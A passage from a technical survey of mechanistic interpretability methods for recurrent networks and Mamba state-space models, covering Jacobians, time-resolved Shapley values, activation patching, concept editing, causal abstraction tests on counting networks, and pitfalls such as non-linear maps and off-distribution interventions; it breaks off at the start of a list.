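$$\delta h_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\delta h_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}$$

The matrix $J_t$ is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in unit $i$ at the next step per unit of change in unit $j$ now, or the effective connection from $j$ to $i$ at that moment. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps follows a disturbance further. In a common kind of RNN, $h_{t+1} = \tanh(Wh_t + Ux_{t+1})$, the entry is

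$$(J_t)_{ij} = (1 - h_{t+1,i}^2)\,W_{ij}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ stays fixed after training, but the effective connection changes with the state of the receiving unit. A weight of 2 gives an effective connection of 2 when that unit is at 0, but only about 0.2 when it is at 0.95, where the tanh curve is nearly flat.

The two methods can give very different results, because the Jacobian describes the effect of small changes and an ablation is rarely small. Suppose a sending unit at 1 connects with a weight of 3 to a receiving unit that has no other input, which puts the receiving unit at 0.995. The effective connection is about 0.03, so the linear rule predicts that removing the sender would lower the receiver by 0.03, but the receiver would actually drop to 0.

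Researchers must also choose where to linearize the network. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) describes the standard procedure as computing the Jacobian near a network's equilibrium points. That suits a network at rest in a remembered state, but a network switching between states may be far from any equilibrium. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of simulated zebrafish circuits, averages the Jacobian over 11 probe states with the external input set to zero. This is a sensible way to estimate fixed wiring, but averaging discards information about when each component acts on the memory.

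Linearizing along the network's actual trajectory preserves the timing, but the result describes only that run. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), an RNN receives a signal and pure noise at alternate steps. The Jacobian entry for a noise step can be zero even though the weights contain a route from that step's input to the output.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* combines the two methods and first tests them on two tasks with known mechanisms. The first task uses a ring attractor, a network that stores a position as a bump of activity on a ring of units. The combined method recovered the circuits behind bumps that stayed still, travelled and jumped. The second task is to infer the hidden state of a random process, and the selected circuits matched the full network's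 decoding performance.

The main application is a context-dependent flip-flop task. A flip-flop is a memory that keeps its value until an input switches it. The networks obeyed Dale's law, so each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them. The analysis found distinct circuits for holding the memory, switching it, and controlling it by context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuits, while the switching circuits drew on inhibitory units at the transitions. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and a separate gating circuit reconfigured. A map averaged over the whole run would have merged the memory and gating circuits.

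*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* applies the same combination to RNNs with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. It reports that VIP units, which represent a class of inhibitory neurons, help process unexpected stimuli, and that static analyses miss their contributions at specific times. Further experiments suggest that the VIP units' intrinsic timing drives how prediction errors form in the network. The interventions were on the model, so the findings are only a hypothesis about the animals' brains.

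*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes in more detail a component that acts only briefly. Its networks receive random noise and occasionally jump between two clusters of states. Some units integrate the noise and drive a set of "kick neurons", which trigger the jumps. The experimenters ran intact and altered networks for 60 steps from the same state, with identical noise (a technique called common random numbers), so that any difference came from the intervention. Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise that drove them, stopped the jumps, while control ablations of other neurons did not.

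Silencing the neurons also changed the network's stability in a way consistent with a return to a single resting state, so it may have altered the dynamics as well as removed the kicks. Silencing them only around the time of an expected jump would help separate these effects.

### A quiet unit with a large contribution

Shapley values can also be computed at each time step. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with a cellist who plays the same notes as the rest of her section for most of a concert but has one outstanding short solo. Her overall score might be mediocre despite the solo. The method lesions many combinations of units, as before, but compares the outputs at every time step. This gives each unit a curve showing its contribution over time, and at each moment the curves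 add up to the intact network's output.

They first applied the method to 30 sine waves feeding one artificial neuron. When the neuron simply added its inputs, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through a tanh function, the contributions became warped. An example with two inputs shows why. If both are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each input's share is 0.48. If the second input changes to −1, the output is 0, and the shares are 0.76 and −0.76. The first input is 1 in both cases, but its contribution rises by more than half because the second input changed.

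They then trained a 36-unit echo state network, an RNN with fixed random internal weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. After learning a chaotic time series, the network had to continue it on its own. Unit 32's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the output was large. The correlation between activity and contribution ranged from positive to negative across the units. Output weights explained part of the mismatch. The unit with the largest weight had little activity but a widely varying contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight was very active but its contribution varied little. The rest of the mismatch arose because removing some units changed how the remaining ones interacted.

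Someone who had only recorded this network would probably have dismissed unit 32. The curves measure the unit's contribution at each step, but if a lesion is in place from the start, the contribution at step 200 includes the effects of the unit's absence during the first 199 steps. In a network that feeds its output back into itself while generating a chaotic series, even a small early error can grow, so a large late contribution may partly reflect drift. A lesion applied only around step 200 would be better evidence that the unit acts then.

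### Two places to intervene in Mamba

State-space language models make the location of memory easier to study, because their equations separate storing from reading. Each layer of Mamba computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$
$$y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the recurrent state, $x_t$ is the layer's processed input at the current token, and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how much of the input enters it, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out of it. $D_t$ lets the input bypass the state. Mamba computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input at each token.

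Researchers can intervene on the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer at a single token, or on the recurrent state, which passes from token to token within a layer. Suppose a one-number state stores a 1 at the first token, keeps it unchanged afterward ($A_t = 1$, $B_t = 0$), and is read out only at the fifth ($C_5 = 1$, with $C_t = 0$ before that and no bypass). The layer then outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so its output at the third token doesn't show that the state holds a 1. Doubling the state at that token doubles the final output, but changing only the input $x_3$ has no effect because $B_3 = 0$. Editing the residual stream at that token could still change the final output by changing $A_3$ or $B_3$, which could erase or overwrite the memory.

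The first circuit studies of Mamba, in 2024, identified parts of this timing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used a 48-layer model and a version of the indirect-object task with three names instead of two. They patched each layer's input at each token position and found the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. In another experiment, they blocked task-specific information from moving between tokens, then restored one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. Every resulting set of restored layers included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0.

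Patching the state of layer 39 at each position showed that it carried each name from one token after the name until the end of the prompt. The layer's output mattered only at the last token. The one-token delay comes from a short convolution, a weighted mix of the current input and the few before it, applied before the recurrent state. Like the context state of a long short-term memory network, the convolution is a second store of history that restoring $s_t$ alone would miss. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also replaced one name with another by subtracting the first name's average representation from the input to the state and adding the second's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time.

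*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same delay in a 24-layer Mamba performing induction (continuing a sequence like A B … A with B). The state of layer 17 just before the second A mattered most, and the key information had entered it one token after the first B. Here too, the convolution had merged A and B before they reached the state. Neither study could explain why the models write to the state late.

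Interventions on the recurrent block can also improve a model. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* multiplied selected activations by fixed factors while models were running, which raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, the selection kept 668 of 768 candidate subspaces, so the gain is weak evidence of which ones hold a given memory. The scaling applied throughout each run, so the result can't show when they act on it.

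### Reading a concept and using it

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the two places in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. It uses the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivative of the model's final activations with respect to an internal activation over 1,000 text passages. The lens uses this average to turn any activation into a ranked list of the words that activation tends to promote. The test prompts required an intermediate concept distinct from the answer. In the table for Mamba-2, a score of 1 means that, for every prompt, the lens ranked the right concept first in at least one layer, and a score of 0 means that the concept never reached the top 100.

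| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state also did better than the residual stream on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1, and on four or five in the two versions of Mamba-3. One prompt was a question about what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed the words about the border, then returned to first place at the last token. As in the one-number example, the layer seems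 to store a value that it doesn't read out until later. This pattern didn't appear on a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" never entered the state lens's top 100 but the model answered correctly.

The amount of memory the lens recovers depends on how many layers the analyst examines. After Mamba-1 read an 80-word list, the lens recovered 0.3 words from its state when applied to only some layers, and 7.5 when applied to all 63 layers it could cover. Wang and Reid also report 2.1 words for Pythia, a transformer, but that figure covers only its residual stream, not its attention cache.

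The lens is itself an average, so it can poorly represent the local maps it combines, especially in early layers. Wang and Reid computed exact Jacobians at 200 separate text positions in Mamba-2's residual stream and measured their cosine similarity, where 1 would mean identical directions. The Jacobians were almost unrelated at layer 0, with an average similarity of 0.033, but the average rose to 0.537 by layer 56.

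To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another. Let $a$ be the direction for the old concept and $b$ the direction for the new one. A signed edit moves the activation's component along $a$ over to $b$:

$$x_{\text{signed}} = x + (x \cdot a)(b - a)$$

A negative $x \cdot a$ pushes the activation away from the new concept. They propose a guarded edit that replaces $x \cdot a$ with its absolute value, so it always pushes towards the new concept. They made the edits at every token of the prompt, in layers from the middle half of the network.

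In one test the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeded if the new concept entered the top five predictions. In the other, a two-hop test, the model had to answer a question about the new concept. Guarded edits gave these results:

| Model | Place edited | New concept named | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Residual stream | 93% | 5 of 90 |
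| Mamba-1 | State | 65% | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-1 | Both | 96% | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | Residual stream | 87% | 12 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | State | 77% | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | Both | 99% | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | Residual stream | 98% | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | State | 91% | 16 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | Both | 93% | 0 of 90 |

The edits to the state alone are good evidence that its contents can reach the output, since random directions of matched size succeeded at most 10 times in 728. Getting the models to reason from the new concept was much harder. The unedited models answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so in some failures the model may not have known the answer about the new concept either.

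When Wang and Reid edited both places, the models often answered wrongly by naming the new concept itself. Mamba-1 did this 55 times in 90, Mamba-2 37 times and Mamba-3 74 times. For example, after a switch from Einstein to Newton, a model asked for the scientist's first name answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". An older method, which exchanges the activation's coordinates along the two directions, usually failed by leaving the model's first predicted token unchanged.

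The best place to intervene depends on the model and the kind of edit. Mamba-3 got 16 answers right when only its state was edited, but 11 of those turned into the bare concept when the residual stream was edited as well. With signed edits, Mamba-3 answered 3 questions after residual edits, 12 after state edits and 14 after both, so editing both places isn't harmful in itself. In Mamba-1, signed edits produced 10 answers when applied to the residual stream and 1 when applied to the state, although the state edit covered only 12 of the 33 layers in the range.

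Wang and Reid don't identify the mechanism. They suggest that the new concept may compete with the answer for the output, conflict with the rest of the prompt, or disrupt the relation that the question asks about. They also suggest that the dose may accumulate, as with the repeated additions to the leaky unit. Because the edits covered every token, they also can't show at which token the model reads the concept. Windowed edits could address both problems.

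Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in all 33 middle layers, and the model kept all 37 of its initially correct answers. This does not settle whether the model needs that readable content. It may not use those directions, or the residual stream may have supplied the same information, as backup heads do in a transformer.

### Memory outside the network

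An agent may not need to store a memory inside itself at all. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the loop between an agent and its environment as four equations:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$
$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

The world state $w_t$ produces an observation $o_t$, which updates the agent's memory $m_t$, which determines the action $a_t$. The random seed $\omega$ makes every run repeatable. The past can affect the present action through $m$, or through $w$ if earlier actions left a trace in the world.

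Their test uses a T-shaped maze. A tile at the start shows where the reward will be, grass for the left end and sand for the right, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. One agent had an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer. The other had no internal memory, yet it solved the maze almost as reliably. Déletang and colleagues suspected that an agent could do this by moving to the correct side of the wide corridor as soon as it saw the cue, then following the nearest wall. To check, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall after three steps. The table gives the probability of reaching the correct end, estimated from 1,000 runs with the push and 1,000 without.

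| Cue and intervention | Agent with LSTM | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The history-carrying state of the agent without memory was its position. The push was a pulse intervention, but its effect lasted to the end because nothing in the maze moved the agent back. Observation alone would not have revealed the difference between the two agents, since both took the direct route when left alone.

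The test depends on guessing which feature of the environment might hold the memory, and pushing the agent would not reveal a memory stored in another feature. When the push made the LSTM agent's position disagree with its internal memory, the agent followed its memory. This doesn't show whether the agent could have used its position as a backup if the memory had failed. An experimenter could test that by clearing the LSTM's hidden state and context state halfway down the corridor without moving the agent.

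## When does a simpler causal model describe a recurrent network?

To explain what a network does with a memory, researchers often want a description in ordinary terms, such as that the network keeps a running count. Locating the memory and measuring its effect don't provide this. Such a description is a small causal model, with a variable for the count and a rule for updating it. Very different programs can give the same outputs, so it isn't enough for the small model to match the network's behaviour. Under the stricter test of causal abstraction, the two must also agree when someone intervenes on them.

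### The commuting condition

Let $L$ be the detailed model (the network), $H$ the simple one, and $\tau$ a mapping that translates the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as

$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

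for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the mapping covers. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and then translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same place.

Experimenters use interchange interventions to test whether a simpler causal model describes a recurrent network. They patch an activation from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. They make the same swap for the matching variable in the simpler model, and its output is the prediction for the network. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches this prediction.

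Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$$
$$h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The simple model stores each input separately and then combines them. Matching the first input to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$ fails when the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the first variable takes its value from the source. The simple model then has two 1s and outputs "true". The network has $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, which sum to 1.54, so it outputs "false".

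The guess fails only because it is about individual units. The hidden state is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and swapping $x_1$ then gives the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. With the network's weights frozen, it adjusts a rotation matrix $Q$ by gradient descent until the outputs after swaps match the simple model's predictions as often as possible. Each swap follows the formula

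$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates assigned to the variable. The formula rotates both hidden states, takes the marked coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back.

Even a perfect score may not show what the variable represents. In one test, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. The search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether the first of these words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis split this variable into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them.

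### What the condition demands of a memory

A recurrent network updates its state by $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Suppose that the simple model has a state of its own with the rule $s_t = g(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. The commuting condition then has to hold at each update:

$$\tau(f(h, x)) = g(\tau(h), x)$$

This must be true for every next input $x$ and every state $h$ that the network can be in, including states that an intervention has just altered. If it is, and the outputs also match, the two models agree at every step of the run. For example, if someone changes the count at step 5, the states from step 6 onward must follow the counting rule from the new value.

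The simple model also needs a separate copy of the count for each step. Geiger and colleagues, in their theory paper on causal abstraction, point out that simplifying a causal model can create cycles that the detailed model lacks. Merging all the copies of the count into one variable would create such a cycle by bringing back the loop that unrolling removed.

A single correct output after a swap is weak evidence that the condition holds. For example, a network's state might contain two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 3. The output depends on $a$, but the update sets both numbers to $b - 1$. Changing $a$ to 1 gives the correct output for a count of 1. One step later, both numbers are 2, as they would have been without the change. An experimenter who checked only the first output would conclude that $a$ is the count, when $b$ is the number the network carries forward.

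### Three programs for one counting task

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applied this kind of test to small networks that had learned to match quantities. Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens (D), followed by a trigger (T). The network must then produce the same number of response tokens (R), followed by an end token. In the main version, the demonstration tokens come in three interchangeable kinds. No token represents a number, and training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17.

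At least three programs solve the task:

- Up-Down keeps one count. It adds 1 for each D and subtracts 1 for each R, and a second variable, the phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when the count is 0 in the response phase.
- Up-Up keeps two counts, one of the Ds and one of the Rs, and stops when they are equal.
- The context-distributed program keeps no count. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, gives each D a value of +1 and each R a value of −1, and adds them up. It stops when the sum is 0 after the trigger.

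Their outputs are identical, but they respond differently to swaps. Take D T R as the base sequence. The network has seen one D and produced one R, so it should stop. Take D D D as the source. Under Up-Down, the swap replaces a count of 0 with a count of 3 and leaves the phase alone:

| Moment | Count | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the swap | 3 | R |
| After reading that R | 2 | R |
| After a second R | 1 | R |
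| After a third R | 0 | end |

The network should therefore produce three more response tokens. Under Up-Up, swapping the count of Ds gives 3 Ds against 1 R, so the network should produce only two more. Grant and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if the network got every remaining response token and the end token right. Their accuracy measure therefore tests the update rule as well as the next answer.

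They trained LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a single hidden state. For the LSTMs they searched both carried states together. All the networks solved more than 99% of trials without intervention. On the main version of the task, the interchange accuracies were:

| Variable | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down: count | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| Up-Down: phase | 0.937 | 0.991 |
| Up-Up: count of Ds | 0.481 | 0.542 |
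| Up-Up: count of Rs | 0.417 | 0.537 |

This is strong evidence that the network carries a count that goes up and then down, at least under rotations. But each trial contained only one swap, so the scores don't measure whether a second swap would still work after the first.

An exact integer variable is a good approximation of what these networks carry, but it gets worse as the numbers grow. The count isn't perfectly discrete. In the GRUs, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, perhaps partly because the networks were trained more on small numbers. The count also doesn't sit in particular neurons. In a 20-unit LSTM, two neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping both of them gave an accuracy of only 0.399.

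The result also depends on seemingly minor details of the task. When the demonstration and response used the same token, the GRU's accuracy for the Up-Down count fell to 0.370, while the LSTM's stayed at 0.958. Neither Up-Down nor Up-Up describes the plotted states of one GRU well. The states moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped back to the start of a parallel line, and then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the quantity.

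Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map, which allows the directions for different variables to overlap. Accuracy for the Up-Down count rose to 0.991, but the two Up-Up counts also scored 0.974 and 0.981. Both programs fit because the Up-Down count is the number of Ds minus the number of Rs, and a linear map can convert one description into the other. Another program, based on progress along a fixed interval, reached only 0.894, so linear maps don't fit every program equally well. Someone who had tested only one of the two counting programs could easily have concluded that the network runs it.

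### A running count or a fresh sum

Two-layer transformers solved the same task without a running count. The accuracy for the Up-Down count was only 0.111 in transformers without position information and 0.127 in those with it. Swapping the value that a single token contributes, as in the context-distributed program, gave much higher accuracies of 0.882 and 0.800, respectively. The transformers with position information seem to have relied partly on token position, since their accuracy was higher when filler tokens broke the link between position and quantity.

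Partway through a transformer's responses, Grant and colleagues replaced its entire internal state at the latest token, after the first layer, with the state from another sequence. On 96.4% of trials, the transformer continued as it would have without the replacement. In a recurrent network, the same operation would have replaced all its stored information about earlier tokens.

Grant and colleagues call a solution Markovian if the current state contains everything about the past that the future depends on. A recurrent network has to work this way, because its state is the only route from earlier tokens to later ones. They call the transformers' solution anti-Markovian because the model goes back to the earlier tokens at each step.

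These transformers have too few layers to pass a count from token to token. Within one layer, a token's state can draw on other tokens only as they were after the previous layer. The model must compute each token's count before it can compute the next token's, so each step takes another layer, and a two-layer model can pass the count along for at most two steps. Grant and colleagues use this to prove that passing a state along in this way requires at least as many attention layers as steps.

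The proof assumes that each new state must come from the one before it, but counting does not require that. Attention can combine all the earlier tokens at once. If each D contributes +1, each R contributes −1, and all tokens receive equal weight, their average is zero exactly when their sum is. A token's state could therefore contain a correct count after a single layer. The model would still compute the next token's count from the sequence rather than from that earlier count. In a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified task, adding one more token's contribution to the attention sum moved the end token to the predicted place every time.

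Patching a single state therefore tests different things in the two designs. In a recurrent network, the complete state at step 30 carries all the information the network retains about the history, so if swapping it has no effect, the difference between the two histories doesn't matter for what follows. In a shallow transformer, the keys and values of the first 29 tokens stay in the attention cache, and the model can rebuild the count from them, so a swap with no effect doesn't show whether the model uses a count. To replace the history, an experimenter would also have to change the earlier cache entries or intervene on what each token contributes.

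Grant and colleagues note that a transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, because the text carries a running state from step to step. Replacing one of the model's internal states would not change the count already written in the text.

### Tests with known hidden states

In the counting task, nobody knows in advance which program a network has learned. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, by Abdullah X (2026), uses data whose generating process, at least, is known exactly. The data come from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states, each emitting visible symbols with fixed probabilities. X trained two-layer transformers to predict the symbols from processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The processes all had the same transition probabilities but differed in how much the symbols revealed about the state. In the easy version, three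 of the four states each emitted one particular symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any symbol more than 25% of the time.

All 15 transformers predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor. X grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters, used labelled sequences to match each cluster to a hidden state, and estimated how often new sequences moved from cluster to cluster. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these estimates and the true transition probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The shuffled control used the same clusters in scrambled order.

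| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, untrained transformers did nearly as well as trained ones, so the apparent success in recovering the transitions is weak evidence of what training produced. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the hard version, the four-state description failed completely, even though the models still predicted nearly optimally.

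This failure makes sense, because the best predictor has no access to the hidden state either. It keeps a probability for each of the four states and updates them as symbols arrive. Even in the easy version, the most probable state is the true one only 55.7% of the time. Four separate clusters are a crude summary of these smoothly varying probabilities, and the summary gets worse as the symbols become less informative.

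X also intervened on the activations. One test replaced an activation with the average of a chosen cluster and measured the distance between the model's prediction and the true symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy version, the distance fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the correct cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard version, the correct and wrong clusters gave almost the same distance, 0.0223 and 0.0228. Another test swapped natural activations. In the easy version, donors from a different cluster changed the output much more than donors from the same cluster, but in the hard version there was almost no difference.

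The forcing test covered only the prediction at the altered token. The transition probabilities came from undisturbed runs, so nobody checked whether the states after an intervention would follow the transition rule. Given the counting results, it would be surprising if they did in a two-layer transformer. The evidence supports using four states as a rough description of the easy and medium models' activations, but not treating them as variables that the models update.

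### Maps that can align almost anything

The choice of mapping already mattered when a linear map fitted two counting programs to one GRU. With unrestricted non-linear maps, the problem becomes much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps can align any network with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
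- Activations at every layer still identify the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each hidden state identifying its input. This lets a sufficiently flexible map compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then select a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The network only outputs a result that the map has already computed.

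Philosophers faced a similar difficulty in deciding what makes a physical system a computer. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), early accounts required little more than a mapping from physical states to computational ones. After a series of "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that the criteria had to be stricter.

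This problem also arises in practice. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including before that point.

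Two findings are good replies to this objection. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data, its accuracy was low, so the map had at least partly memorised the names. Linear maps also followed the model's own progress much more closely than nonlinear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify treating this as support for linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. It is sensible to fix the type of map in advance, try it on an untrained network, and test it on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it, though repeated analyses may still disagree.

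Memory should help with part of this problem, although this is an inference that Sutter and colleagues did not test. If a swap counts as correct only when every remaining answer is right, an untrained recurrent network will usually fail, because its own updates have to produce the later answers. This test is less useful for identifying which program a network uses once it has learned the task. A powerful map could read the full history from the state, find another history with the desired count, and insert the state that history produces. The network would then continue correctly whatever program it uses.

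### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even a rotation can mislead if the search rewards large effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine published results in which copying a learned part of a state changes the output more than copying the whole state does. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

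In their two-dimensional example, the state changes by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ between the base and source inputs, and the output depends on the state through $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta = 1$. Copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. When $d$ is halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, this is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207, and the perpendicular direction accounts for the remaining −0.207.

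The learned part has the larger effect because it moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of input does not affect. If the output instead responds only to the second coordinate, so that $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only the part along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for such inflated effects in fourteen language models. Patching the whole last state before the output has exactly the total effect of switching inputs. Distributed alignment search with its usual objective, which keeps rewarding a more probable target answer, exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the total effect instead of the largest possible effect, the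 result was typically within about 3% of the total effect.

Earlier in the network, in six smaller models, copying the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the verb of a film review, copying the whole state at layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while copying the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the excess at such sites came from attention, because the learned direction could draw attention to a position when the natural change did not. The sites where the learned direction works are therefore a poor guide to where the network normally processes the information.

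The remedy is to report the whole-state effect next to the learned one. This should be easier in a recurrent network than in a transformer. If an experimenter copies all the carried states at one step, in every layer, and keeps the later inputs the same, the patch replaces everything that could transmit the earlier difference, so its effect is exactly that of switching histories. In a transformer, information can still bypass a patch at one token through other tokens, as in the counting transformers, so even the whole-state effect depends on what those tokens contribute.

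The counting task itself offers some protection against overshooting, because pushing the count too far produces the wrong number of tokens. A task that measures only which of two answers the model scores higher offers much less protection.

### States that the network never produces

The third objection is that a swap may create a state that never occurs in a real run, even though both of its parts come from real runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The paper also measures shifts away from the natural states for three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment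 search.

Such a shift can be harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. It is more serious if it activates a normally inactive part of the network. One of their worked examples has three hidden units and two classes of input, A and B. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network output "A", as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, only the third unit is active after this change. The intervention succeeds through a route that no real A input uses, so it reveals little about how the network normally recognises A.

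The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a context value enters after the patched layer. The patched network answers "A" when this value is below 0.75 and "C", a third class, when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network would not answer "C" for any context value below 1. Tests that use only values below 0.75 would miss the damage.

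In that example, the altered state passes through the network once. Feeding it back could make the problem worse, although what follows is inference. The update would receive a state unlike any it received in training, and might produce another unfamiliar state. The deviation could fade, persist or grow. Each later input would also act as a new context. If the third unit kept its unusual activity while the context value went from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the network would output "A", "A" and then "C". A swap could pass the test at the next step but cause an error several steps later, which the experimenter might mistake for a normal effect of the swapped variable.

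Grant, Han and colleagues propose keeping swapped states close to natural ones. Their method averages natural states that have the intended values of all the variables and, during the search, penalises swapped states for their distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In small artificial tasks, the penalty also helped the learned map work on classes left out of its training. They caution that swapped states closer to natural ones may still activate silent parts.

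The same idea suggests a check for recurrent networks. In the worked swap above, the altered state should represent a count of 3 in the response phase. The network reaches such a state naturally after five demonstration tokens, the trigger and two response tokens. An experimenter could run the network from the altered state and from this natural one on the same inputs, recording the answers and the distance between the two states at every step. If the answers match but the states drift apart, the swap may have worked through some other mechanism.

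## Does a network restore what an intervention removed?

When an altered state drifts back towards its natural course, the intervention may end up with no visible effect. That makes small effects hard to interpret, because a change to a state can meet any of four fates:

- It persists, because the network carries the altered value forward.
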